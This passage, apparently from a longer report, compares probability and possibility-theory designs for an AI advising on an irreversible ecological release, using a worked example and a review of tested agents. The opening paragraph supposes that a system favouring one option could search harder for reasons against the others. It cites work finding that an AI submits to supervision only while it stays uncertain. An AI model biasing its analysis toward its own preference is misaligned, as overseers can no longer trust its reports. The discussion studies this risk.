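The AI itself might have the most at stake in the choice. A system that favoured one option could search harder for reasons against the others, and no representation of uncertainty would prevent this. The agency could have someone else set the degree of each hypothesis the system proposes. It should also make sure the system never becomes completely certain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models an AI that can act or defer to a supervisor who can't detect small differences in value. In this model, the AI will submit to supervision in every case only if it has some uncertainty. This result is a reason to keep R on the list,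 though it doesn't favour either probability or its alternatives.

### Probabilities inside models, possibilities over them

Precise probabilities suit only some parts of the decision, so the system could combine them with degrees of possibility. Suppose it has three ecological models of the release, each of which gives exact probabilities for W, F and H. The system has no basis for assigning a probability that a given model is right, so it gives each model a degree of possibility.

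| Model | Possibility | W | F | H | Expected utility of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results carry over | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The change fades in the wild | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The change reaches other species | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The pessimistic rule can then treat each model as a state and the expected utility under that model as the result. For each model, the system takes the larger of the expected utility and 1 minus the model's possibility, which gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The smallest is 0.6, which is above the 0.45 for holding off, so the rule ranks releasing the mosquitoes higher.

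This design answers part of the objection about catastrophes, because each model can represent the difference between a chance of one in a thousand and one in a million, and can add up the probabilities of a thousand routes to catastrophe. It still handles uncertainty between models crudely. If the third model's possibility rose to 0.6, the pessimistic value would fall to 0.4 and the system would recommend holding off, however good the other two models' results were.

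The system could also interpret the possibilities as upper limits on probability, as Martin and colleagues do. The third model then has a probability of at most 0.1, and the second and third together have at most 0.5. The lowest expected utility is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.67. If the third model's possibility rose to 0.6, the lowest expected utility would fall to 0.50. The system would still recommend the release, but under the pessimistic rule it would not. An agency that uses a mixed design therefore still has to choose between the two interpretations of possibility.

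Existing systems have similar structures. The network that Ni and colleagues trained assigns degrees of possibility to lists of class probabilities. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built can combine models using weights when there are grounds for them. Otherwise, it keeps an unweighted set of models and plans for the worst one. Each model is either in the set or out of it, whereas degrees of possibility let a far-fetched model count for less than a plausible one.

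None of these designs covers R, the hypothesis that all three models are wrong. R contains no probabilities, so the system has to assign it a possibility and a utility without a model. If the system kept the original possibility of 0.6 and utility of 0 for R, the pessimistic rule would again recommend holding off.

### What researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have tested an AI agent that uses potential surprise, possibility theory or ranking functions to make a single, irreversible choice that alters the world. Researchers have developed planning methods based on possibility theory, but mainly to study their logic and speed. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, still lacks comprehensive methods for intervals and sets of probabilities.

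The infra-Bayesian agent is the nearest tested example. In an environment with unknown probabilities, it did better in the worst case than ordinary learning agents. It also made the best choice in Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's decision and set the prizes accordingly. But Aryal and colleagues tested it on small problems with a few known outcomes, in which the agent's actions don't change the situation it faces next. A crucial decision usually has many possible outcomes, some of them unknown, and it changes the situation the agent faces afterwards.

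*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a separate controller to choose whether an agent should act, gather evidence, ask a question or call for a person. The controller learns by comparing different actions from the same point, since a successful run doesn't reveal whether another action would have worked as well with fewer resources. Developers can return to that point as often as they like in a simulation, but after a crucial decision no one can go back to see what the other choice would have done.

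A fair test would still be possible. Researchers could build several hundred simulated worlds, each with a different irreversible decision, and hide some of the possible outcomes from the agents. Each tested agent would make one choice per world and never return to it, and other agents in that world would respond to the choice. The researchers could then compare the results of agents using probabilities, possibilities, ranks and mixtures. Shackle might object that this turns crucial decisions into a series. The researchers would use that series to compare agents, but each agent would still have to choose without knowing which outcomes were hidden.
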